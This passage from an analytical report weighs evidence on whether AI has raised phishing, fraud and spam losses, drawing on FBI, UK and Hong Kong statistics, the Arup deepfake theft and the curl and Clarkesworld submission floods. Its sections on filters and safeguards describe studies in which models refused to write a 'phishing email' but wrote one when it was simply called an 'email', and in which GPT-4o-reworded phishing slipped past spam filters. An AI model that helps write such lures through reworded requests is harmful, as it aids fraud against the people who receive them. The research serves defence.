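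The growth in phishing and spoofing losses is hard to trust. Losses rose 11.5-fold while complaints about the same crimes fell by more than a third. Over the same period, complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064, or from 1% to 25% of the category. It is more likely that the FBI, or the people who file complaints, changed how they record age or choose a category than that criminals changed their targets so completely in two years.

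Phishing and spoofing also made up only 1% of the losses in 2025. This figure understates the cost of phishing, because the FBI assigns complaints to types such as BEC or personal data breach even when the crime began with a phishing email. For example, it recorded a further $360 million in losses from account takeovers by criminals posing as bank support staff. Changes in the phishing category are therefore a poor measure of how much money phishing helps criminals steal.

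### Deepfakes and the Arup theft

Reported losses from cloned voices and faces are small. The FBI recorded just over $5 million in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which criminals use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. That is about $1 of every $4,000 in losses reported to it. The true figure could be many times higher, because victims may never learn that the voice was fake.

In a theft five times as large, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup sent criminals HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in January 2024. The theft began with an ordinary phishing email. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, the sender posed as the chief financial officer in the UK and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but dismissed those doubts after joining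 the call, where the officer and other colleagues seemed to be present.

Police believe that the criminals had recorded the video in advance, using clips and speech they found online. Nobody on the call could answer a question, so the fake officer gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext. The criminals sent the rest by instant message. The Standard reported that the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week, before discovering the fraud.

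The deepfake video came late in the fraud. The employee had already responded to the email but was suspicious of it, and the video removed that suspicion. This kind of case is the strongest evidence that AI contributes to losses, because the theft might well have failed without the deepfake. The criminals needed only a convincing recording and an employee unlikely to interrupt a superior, not an AI that could hold a conversation.

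A single theft of this size can distort a whole city's statistics. Lo reported in the South China Morning Post that online scam losses in Hong Kong rose 37% in the first five months of 2024, to HK$2.2 billion, although the number of cases rose by less than 1%. A police insider attributed part of the increase to two deepfake scams. These were probably the Arup case and one in May that cost a trading company nearly HK$4 million. Without them, losses would have risen by about 24%.

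Deepfake fraud was rare in Hong Kong, at least among the cases that police recognised. They recorded only three between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, although a legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold increase in deepfake scams in early 2024. Police also knew of 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities, but nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of one.

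The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* also reported three cases for January to November 2024. One involved more than HK$360 million and a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. Together with the two company cases, the total is about HK$564 million, or 6% of all the money lost to fraud in Hong Kong that year. The real share was lower, because some of the syndicate's victims lived elsewhere in Asia.

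### Losses in Britain and Hong Kong

British losses have hardly changed. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association for British banks, puts total payment fraud at £1.20 billion in 2020, £1.21 billion in 2022 and £1.28 billion in 2025. Losses therefore rose 6% in five years, but fell after inflation. Criminals who target Britons had the same chatbots as those who target Americans, so LLMs alone cannot explain why losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold over the same period.

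However, UK Finance counts fraud that banks have confirmed, including large amounts of card fraud, while the FBI counts fraud that victims choose to report. The British figures therefore depend less on victims' willingness to report it, but they may miss some of the cryptocurrency fraud that dominates the American total.

Although the total was flat, the mix of fraud types changed. Losses from scams in which victims authorise the payment rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Investment scams took a record £221.5 million, twice as much as in 2023 but only 29% more than in 2021, before ChatGPT. UK Finance warns that victims may take years to discover such scams, so some of those recorded in 2025 began much earlier.

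By contrast, losses fell in the scams that depend most on impersonating a known person or company. Losses from criminals posing as bank staff or the police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. CEO fraud, in which the criminal poses as the victim's boss, cost £5.6 million, a total that a single theft like Arup's would have more than quadrupled.

Email was the starting point for 12% of the losses from authorised payments in 2022 and 7% in 2025. Part of this fall may not be real, because the share of losses with an unknown starting point rose from 4% to 24%. Among losses with a known starting point, email's share still fell from about 12.5% to 9%.

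Losses can stay stable even when criminals try harder. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, found 140% more phishing attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. If that increase is typical, banks and customers must have stopped most of the extra attempts before any money left an account.

Total fraud losses in Hong Kong fell 11% in 2025, to HK$8.1 billion, according to *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, a summary by the police force's anti-fraud centre (ADCC). Phishing cases fell 60%, which the police attribute to faster blocking of suspicious calls and websites. Losses from online investment fraud rose 58%. In all three places, investment fraud is growing much faster than the frauds that forecasters most often associated with AI-written email.

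### Cryptocurrency scams that buy AI tools

Investment scammers often take payment in cryptocurrency, whose transactions anyone can inspect, so researchers can compare scammers who bought AI tools with those who apparently did not. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presented such a comparison to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

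Chainalysis found $14 billion in payments to scams in 2025 and expected the total to exceed $17 billion as it identified more of them. Its first count for 2024 was $9.9 billion, later revised to $12 billion, according to ForkLog. Growth was about 40%, both between the first counts and between the revised 2024 total and the expected 2025 total. Scams had already taken more than $12 billion in each of the previous few years, so the increase came more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

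Scams with traceable payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Burns Koven presented the difference as a sign that AI makes scams more efficient, but large gangs are also more likely to buy tools of any kind.

In Chainalysis's data, scams that bought phishing kits took 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. A phishing kit could not plausibly multiply a gang's income by 688, so most of that difference must come from the kind of gang that buys one. The kind of gang probably also explains at least part of the 4.5-fold difference between scams that bought AI tools and regular scams. But the regular scams must include many whose operators use ordinary chatbots or pay for AI by card, which would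 make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Chainalysis could better separate AI's effect from differences between gangs by comparing the same scam's income before and after it bought AI tools.

Burns Koven also concluded that AI was making the larger scams more persuasive, but her figures are better evidence that these scams reach more people. Scams with links to AI sellers received nine times as many payments a day as the others, and their median daily income was also about nine times as high ($4,838 against $518), so the typical payment must have been about the same size in both groups.

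## AI spam outside email

Machine-written text can waste people's time even if it fools nobody, because somebody may have to read it. OpenAI warned of automated spam in 2019, and others later expected AI text to overwhelm the web and anyone who accepts public submissions. Floods of AI-written submissions led a science fiction magazine to stop accepting stories for a few weeks in 2023 and a major software project to stop paying for bug reports in 2026. The web has changed less than forecast. AI writes about half of new articles, while one widely quoted prediction was that it would produce 90% of all online content by 2026.

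### The 90% forecast

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes the prediction to a 2022 Europol report. Unlike most forecasts about phishing, the prediction has a number and a deadline, but "online content" is ambiguous. The term presumably covers images and video as well as text, since the report was about deepfakes. It could also refer to everything on the web or only to new content.

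Forecasts about submissions to magazines and software projects were less precise, but the harm is easier to see. Email providers have spent decades building spam filters, and a blocked email does its target almost no harm. Magazines and software projects had few such filters, and their staff and volunteers had to read each submission before rejecting it, because it might be a good story or a report of a real security flaw.

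### Clarkesworld

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays for short stories and takes submissions from anyone. It usually received about 1,100 a month, according to Quartz. Before October 2022 its editor, Neil Clarke, banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or machine-written stories. Fast Company Middle East reported 50 bans in December, the month after ChatGPT's release, and just under 120 in January 2023. NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023) reported that by noon on 20 February the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. More than 50 submissions had arrived that morning, and Clarke closed submissions.

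The 700 legitimate stories averaged about 35 a day, close to the magazine's normal rate, so the AI stories added to the human ones rather than replacing them. Forecasters had expected the same pattern in phishing. If the staff spent five minutes on each of the 500 AI stories, they lost about 42 hours without finding anything to publish.

In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) blamed the spam on websites and channels that promoted writing as an easy way to make money and steered people toward magazines that pay well and are always open to submissions. He expected detection to get harder and responses to take longer. He also worried that editors would protect themselves by accepting work only at certain times, only from known authors or only from some countries, which would shut out new and foreign writers.

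Clarkesworld received more AI-generated stories after it reopened to submissions in March 2023. Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (June 2024) reported that AI had generated about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 stories the magazine received each month. That is about 750 to 1,250, compared with 500 in the 20 days before it closed.

Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month, excluding AI-generated stories that led to a ban. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024. Stories he suspected of using AI, but not confidently enough to ban the author, also rose by about 130 a month, which accounts for the whole increase. None of the suspected stories reached the second round of reading. The early waves of AI submissions came mostly from outside the United States and were written entirely by AI. By 2025, more people were using AI for part of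 a story, and the US had become the main source.

The magazine has stayed open because Clarke, who also writes its submission software, added an automated check that sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, so that the other readers can focus on human work. Clarke credits the check with getting the magazine through surges much worse than the one that closed it. A human author whose story is wrongly flagged waits between a few hours and two weeks longer for an answer, and the magazine has published some of these stories.

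But his own workload has grown substantially. His fear for foreign writers has come true only in part. Authors in 133 countries submitted work in 2025, although the time he spends on AI submissions has delayed plans for short periods of accepting stories in other languages.

### Amazon's limit on new books

In September 2023 Amazon limited authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day. Amazon said at the time that it had not seen a spike in the number of books published and presented the limit as a protection against abuse, but many people took it as proof of a surge in AI-written books. Amazon did not publish counts from before and after, so the limit is better evidence of concern about AI-written books than of their number. The limit is also loose, since one account can still publish more than 1,000 books a year.

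### curl's bug reports

The software project curl had the same problem as Clarkesworld, but the problem developed very differently. curl is a free program for transferring data, used in phones, cars and televisions. Until early 2026, the project paid bounties to people who found security flaws in the program. This attracted reports of flaws that an LLM had made up, often in long and convincing technical language. In slides for a talk, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were such "slop", but noted that the exact rate was hard to assess.

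The project first tried to discourage the senders. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported that Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) confirmed that the project would still pay no rewards when it returned to HackerOne, its old reporting platform, in March.

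Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop was no longer a problem by April. But security reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled. Nearly all involved AI, and 15% to 16% identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the AI reports began.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money, but Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reported that Stenberg thought the main reason was better tools. Other projects' experience supports this. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and more than 20 other projects told him they saw the same trend, and ending curl's bounty can hardly have changed what people sent them.

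Better reports did not reduce the work. In *ignore the slop*, a May 2026 post, Stenberg put the rate of incoming reports at four to five times that of 2024. If about the same share of them are right, the team has four to five times as many real flaws to fix. A maintainer can close a false report once somebody has recognized it as false, but a true one requires a fix, a public notice and a new release. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours.

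The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, well above the 50 or so that Stenberg had predicted for the whole year in April. That month it also received 45 alleged vulnerabilities in a single email from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
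| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing, though rarely to a security risk. Most were problems that no user had ever run into, and Stenberg was considering whether to stay in the programme. These reports are not spam, because curl asked for them and most are correct. But they take up the same people's time, and forecasters who predicted a flood of worthless text did not anticipate that accurate text could overload its readers too.

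### How much of the web AI writes

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, is the best-known estimate of the share of web articles that are AI-generated. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran them through three AI text detectors. It counted an article as AI-generated if most of the text appeared to be written by AI or with its help.

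| Period | AI share of new articles |
|---|---|
| 12 months after ChatGPT's release | 35.9% |
| 24 months after | 48% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 49.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 50.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

Detector error is a smaller problem here than with email, at least in Graphite's own tests. The detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed under 2% of test articles by recent models, so correcting for both errors would change the 50% estimate by less than one percentage point. However, the tests did not include AI drafts that a person had edited, and many articles now mix human and AI writing, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

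Graphite also included only pages with hidden code that labels them as articles for search engines. Sites that want search traffic are the most likely to add this code and may also be the most eager to publish AI-generated text, so the AI-generated share of all new pages could be lower.

A share of 50% means one AI article for every human one, while Europol's 90% would mean nine.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, found a much lower figure because it included old pages as well as new ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 10% of a July 2026 sample of 10,000 English-language pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third. In early 2026, AI text appeared on about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which is no more than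 the detector flagged on .com pages from before ChatGPT existed.

The Pew figure is still rising, while Graphite's has been flat for more than a year. Both can be right, because the AI share of all pages can keep rising while the AI share of new pages stays flat. Suppose the web has 1,000 old pages, all written by people, and gains 100 new ones a year, half of them written by AI. The AI share of all pages would be 4.5% after one year, 8.3% after two and 11.5% after three.

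The 90% forecast was wrong for text on every available measure, whether the count covers all pages, pages published since ChatGPT's release, or only new articles. None of these studies covers images or video, so the forecast as a whole remains untested.

### Sites that publish nothing else

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts websites that publish mostly AI-written news with little human oversight. Its first count in 2023 found 49 of them in seven languages, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By March 2026 the number had grown 61-fold to 3,006, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues.

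Some of the growth comes from better detection. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that in 2023 NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce. This method could find only sites that had not removed those phrases. NewsGuard (2026) now uses an automated system built with Pangram Labs, which makes one of Graphite's three detectors.

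The recent figures suggest that the new system affects the count. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard's count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. But doubling to about 3,000 in a year takes only about 125 new sites a month, so either such sites have recently begun to appear much faster or NewsGuard has become much better at finding them. NewsGuard also has a commercial reason to stress the growth, because it sells the list to advertisers and platforms.

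### How much of it people see

An AI page that nobody visits doesn't harm readers, so the number of AI pages is a poor measure of harm. In a separate study from October 2025, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). AI's share of the results was therefore about 14%, far below its share of new articles. Part of the gap may exist because search results can include articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite did not measure how many people read the AI articles or the human ones.

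Google had tried to keep such pages out. In March 2024 it announced a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether AI or people write them. It expected this and other changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and a few weeks later it reported a 45% cut. Outsiders cannot check either number, because Google did not publish how it measured them.

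The policy did not immediately stop people from publishing AI articles, as their share rose from 36% to 48% in the year that included the announcement. Graphite suspects the share later plateaued because publishers learned that such articles do badly in search. The timing fits, but nobody has asked the publishers. Other explanations are possible. For example, most of the sites willing to use AI this way may have already started.

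Social media can give AI content a much larger audience than search does. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images drew hundreds of millions of reactions, comments and shares. One post was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views.

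Facebook supplied much of this audience by recommending the images to people who did not follow the pages. Many commenters seemed not to realise that the pictures were artificial. Some pages sent people to websites full of advertisements, while others tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details. These scams spread through unpaid posts, unlike the scam advertisements that security companies have tracked on Facebook. DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that already used AI images heavily, so their study does not measure what share of Facebook's content was AI-generated or whether the total amount of spam had grown.

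## What limits fraud when writing becomes cheap

AI-generated submissions overwhelmed editors and programmers because they had to read every one. In fraud, much of the work falls on the sender, who has to keep up conversations with the people who reply, get into accounts and move money past the banks. LLMs have greatly reduced the work of writing and are starting to reduce the work of conversation. They have done much less to help criminals collect the money, which may be why losses from business email compromise (BEC) have grown so little.

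### Why a scammer might want an absurd email

In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that it helps scammers when most people find their emails about a Nigerian prince's fortune ridiculous. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long conversation, and most people who reply to a plausible email will back out before they pay. An absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the few who reply are much more likely to pay.

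A scammer should therefore pursue a reply only if the chance of payment times the amount exceeds the cost of the conversation. In the invented example below, each victim pays $1,000.

| | Absurd email | Convincing email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 20 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $50 | $5,000 | −$30,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $1 | $9,900 | $19,000 |

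Herley's model also shows that if the share of people who would pay falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the number of victims a scammer finds can fall to a thousandth. This happens because only the most promising targets are still worth the effort.

Schneier and Raghavan accepted this explanation in 2023 but argued that chatbots would make it obsolete. A chatbot can handle hostile or bemused replies at very little cost (bottom row of the table), so the scammer no longer needs to discourage them. They also expected many more people to fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for the prince.

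Both arguments apply only to fraud that involves a conversation. A fake login page takes no extra work for each additional visitor, so people who phish for passwords never had this reason to write badly.

### Scam compounds still use people

The best evidence on how much labour scam conversations take comes from romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship over weeks, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, but 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader or money launderer. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it and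 ran the operation.

Conversation therefore takes most of the labour, as Herley, and Schneier and Raghavan, assumed. But these scammers screen people by asking about their job, family and investment experience in the first few conversations, not by writing clumsily. They then drop people who have little money, reply slowly or remain suspicious. They also routinely use ChatGPT to polish their messages, although people still do most of the chatting. This suggests that screening matters as much as Herley thought, but that scammers may often have written bad English simply because they couldn't write better. However, romance-baiting is a different scam from offering a share of a prince's fortune, and an absurd opening would probably ruin it.

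Schneier and Raghavan's forecast has come true more slowly than they expected. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They mainly used it to translate, improve their tone and draft replies, and they copied and pasted the text by hand. Fewer than 35% described trials of more automated methods, such as having one worker use an LLM to talk to several victims at once. Nobody reported a chatbot that handled the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. The compounds keep these workers in debt with inflated charges.

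The interviews may understate how much scamming is automated. Gressel and colleagues found interviewees partly through aid groups and survivor networks, who know the compounds that depend on forced labour. Those contacts would miss a small gang that runs chatbots from an apartment, because it has no trafficked workers.

The quality of the conversation does not seem to limit fraud. In an experiment by the same researchers, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an LLM. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the LLM more. But the human partners had only six hours of training, the LLM and the humans recommended different apps, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending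 money to a stranger.

Forced labour may not stay cheaper than AI, since AI prices are falling and police raids make large compounds riskier to run. The Chinese studio whose 4,700 AI personas chatted with dating-app users in April 2026 evidently found a commercial model cheap enough, and kept people mainly for video calls and social media. Labour is therefore becoming less of a limit on fraud, because AI helps each worker handle more victims and, in at least one large operation, does most of the chatting. The last stage of romance-baiting has changed less. Gressel and colleagues found that compounds still give it to their most skilled staff, because one mistake can waste weeks of work.

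### The bottleneck after the message

In the 2023 policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, which is about AI models that anyone can download, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the main obstacle to spear phishing is often "downstream safeguards" rather than writing the email. Spam filters may stop the email, and browsers and operating systems may block any malware it carries.

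Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this into a test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what criminals could already do, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The test requires an analyst to describe the threat, the existing risk and defenses, the evidence of added risk, how easily defenses could adapt, and the assumptions behind the answer. Applying it to Hazell's study of emails to members of parliament, they found that the study described the threat clearly but did not analyze whether the emails could get past existing defenses. They stressed that such gaps did not make a study wrong. They mainly asked whether open models add risk compared with closed ones or older technology, but the same steps work for LLMs in general.

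Later field experiments filled part of the gap by showing that AI-written emails can reach people and persuade them to click. The brief's emphasis on malware also doesn't suit some of the costliest frauds, such as BEC and investment fraud, where the victim sends the money and there may be nothing for a browser to block. But the broader claim that the bottleneck comes after the message has held up better. Reported BEC losses rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, even though anyone could write a convincing email with an LLM.

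Forecasts of cheap phishing often left out these later steps. The 2024 article on Schneier on Security claimed that LLMs could automate the entire phishing process and cut its cost by more than 95%. It divided the process into collecting targets, researching them, writing emails, sending them, and checking and improving the results, but didn't include getting the money.

AI companies cannot easily limit fraud by blocking the text, because a phishing email often looks like an ordinary one. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email". Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used moderation filters, which flagged none of them.

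### When personalisation pays

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment on university employees in Braunschweig, reports click rates that can help show when cheap personalisation is worth buying. Suppose an attacker has a fixed list of 7,700 addresses, sending is free, and the published click rates apply to every target. Suppose also that every target has public information online, although only 52% did in the experiment. An LLM-written email costs three cents, while one written by a person costs $4, about seven minutes' work at the average US wage.

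| Email | Click rate | Clicks | Total cost | Cost of each extra click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | 300 | About $0 | – |
| Personalised by LLM | 10.0% | 770 | $231 | $0.49 (over generic) |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | 1,860 | $30,800 | $28 (over LLM) |

Whether the extra clicks are worth their cost depends on how much money a click brings in. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks succeed, which makes a click worth between $0.82 and $10.74. They took the percentages from legitimate online sales because they found no credible figures for fraud. Under these assumptions, LLM personalisation is profitable even at the low end of the range, while personalisation by hand is unprofitable even at the high end. The fairer comparison among employees with public information (10.4% against 5.9%) raises the cost of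 an extra LLM click to $0.66, which is still below the lowest estimate of its value.

Cheap labour can make handwritten emails worth their extra cost. At $2.25 an hour, each email costs about 26 cents, and each additional click compared with LLM-written emails costs about $1.64, less than the $3.20 a click is worth at Heiding and colleagues' middle success rate of 2.35%. However, a senior security researcher wrote the emails in the experiment, and a badly paid or coerced worker might do much worse.

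The attacker also has to build the software, which Heiding and colleagues estimated would take 260 hours and cost $16,120. They calculated how many people an attacker in a low-wage country would have to target to recover that money, using the 54% click rate from their experiment. The last column repeats the calculation with a 10% click rate, close to the Braunschweig result.

| Share of clicks that succeed | Targets needed at a 54% click rate | Targets needed at 10% |
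|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,859 | About 17,000 |
| 2.35% | 10,213 | About 90,000 |
| 0.6% | 54,123 | Never breaks even |

The bottom-right case loses money on every email, mainly because the model includes a minute of the attacker's time for each one. An attacker who rents ready-made software avoids most of the initial cost. But Heiding and colleagues acknowledged that their profit estimates were probably too high, because they left out the time needed to turn a click into money.

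Personalisation is less worthwhile if the attacker can get as many addresses as they want, because they can spend the money on sending generic emails to more people instead. The table shows clicks per dollar at two assumed sending costs, with the same click rates of 3.9% and 10.0%.

| Cost of sending an email | Generic | Personalised for 3 cents | Personalised for 0.3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | 390 | 3.3 | 32 |
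| $0.01 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 7.7 |

When sending email costs almost nothing, generic phishing gets far more clicks per dollar than personalised phishing. Even if filters stopped 99% of generic emails and no personalised ones, generic phishing would still get 3.9 clicks per dollar, compared with 3.3 for emails personalised at three cents each. This may be an important reason so much phishing is still generic. Personalisation makes more sense when targets are scarce, such as the staff of one company or wealthy people.

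The balance could shift as personalisation gets cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of generating a personalised email from social media data at 0.2 to 0.4 cents, not counting the work of collecting the data. The second row of the table uses Heiding and colleagues' estimate that sending costs about one cent per email, because filters start blocking a web domain after roughly 100 emails and a new one costs about $1. With that sending cost, and personalisation at 0.3 cents per email, personalised phishing gets almost twice as many clicks per dollar as generic phishing.

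### Filters

LLMs can help phishing get past filters. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o reword 600 phishing emails from a public collection. They told it to remove urgent language, deadlines and sums of money, and to greet the recipient by name. In a second version, they also gave it three examples of successful rewording. They then tested Gmail's spam filter, the commercial filter Proofpoint and the free filter SpamAssassin.

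| Filter | Originals missed | Reworded emails missed | Missed after rewording with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |

Gmail let through more than ten times as many emails after the second kind of rewording. If that happened with real phishing, it would matter far more than the difference in click rates between generic and personalised emails. But the originals came from a well-known collection, so the filters may have learned to recognise them or similar emails. Newly written human emails might also have got through more often than the originals, but the study did not test any. Filters can also identify a large campaign by its senders, links and volume, which rewording does not change.

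Filters can adapt to the new wording. Afane and colleagues retrained three simple classifiers on LLM-reworded emails, which improved their accuracy on such emails by 10% to 13%. Filters can also use LLMs. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails. Its lowest detection rate was 81%, on ordinary phishing from public databases, and it did better on AI-written emails.

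AI is probably making it easier for attackers who write carefully to get their emails delivered, at least until filters catch up. The filter at the university in Braunschweig, for example, missed almost all the personalised emails. Attackers who send millions of emails benefit least, because they still need a steady supply of new domains.

### Logins and payments

A stolen password is much less useful if the account requires multi-factor login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Suppose two in five people who click also type in their password. In the example with 7,700 addresses, generic phishing would yield 120 passwords and LLM-personalised phishing 308. If nine in ten accounts had a second check that the attacker could not pass, the attacker would get into only 31 accounts with personalised emails, compared with 120 with generic emails and no second check. The Braunschweig researchers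 recommended multi-factor login for this reason, along with limits on what each account can access.

Some criminals, including customers of EvilTokens, now get around the second check by having the victim complete it. That method works without AI-written lures, so AI writing has done little to weaken this limit.

Criminals also need somewhere to send the money. Many use money mules, people who let stolen money pass through their bank accounts. Banks can refuse a suspicious transfer or close the account that receives it. If a gang's mules can take 50 payments before banks close their accounts, the gang earns no more by persuading 100 victims to pay than by persuading 50.

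British data fit this explanation. Payment fraud in Britain has hardly grown, although some financial institutions saw far more phishing attempts in 2025. Investment fraud has grown much faster in both Britain and the US. Its victims often pay in cryptocurrency, which is harder for a bank to stop or recover once it has left the victim's account. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years. This suggests that cryptocurrency has done more than AI to ease the payment limit, although investment fraud may have grown for other reasons.

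AI has helped fraudsters get paid. Software can search a stolen mailbox for an invoice payment worth diverting, and a deepfake can persuade an employee to transfer money, as happened at Arup. But insiders told Gressel and colleagues that laundering was too important to automate.

### Whether the warnings prompted the defenses

If forecasters' warnings about AI phishing led companies to improve their filters and banks to check more payments, those warnings may have prevented the predicted surge. Schneier and Raghavan themselves expected defenses to catch up eventually. In Kapoor and colleagues' test, analysts also predict how defenders will respond.

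Warnings about AI-generated phishing could have led email providers to improve their filters before attacks began. Afane and colleagues used an LLM to create phishing emails and then trained classifiers to catch them, without waiting for criminals to write any. An email provider could have done the same, but there is no public evidence that the warnings led Gmail or Proofpoint to improve their filters.

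The timing also makes it unlikely that warnings about AI caused all of the fall in phishing in 2023. APWG's count fell sharply in May, the month after Schneier and Raghavan's essay, and one essay could hardly have changed the world's defenses so quickly. Earlier warnings had more time to work, but part of the fall came from Freenom's decision to stop giving away web addresses. Cheap forced labour, which is not a defense, slowed the automation of romance scams.

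Defenders may also have been responding to attacks rather than forecasts. The editor of Clarkesworld built his automated check after AI-written stories flooded the magazine. Heiding and colleagues noted that the large profits in their model might last only until people and companies adapted. People and companies could adapt even if nobody had predicted the attacks.

Dated records from email providers and banks would be the most direct evidence of whether a company paid for a particular defense because of a forecast, before it had seen the attacks. Providers could also run their 2022 filters on current phishing. If the old filters missed far more AI-written emails than the new ones, better filtering would explain at least part of the missing surge, but the test wouldn't show what prompted the improvement.

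Researchers could compare organisations that strengthened their defenses after an early warning with similar ones that waited. If AI-written fraud surged only among those that waited, the warning was probably right and helped the others avoid the surge. If neither group saw a surge, the forecasters probably overestimated the threat, unless the first group's defenses had made the attacks unprofitable everywhere.
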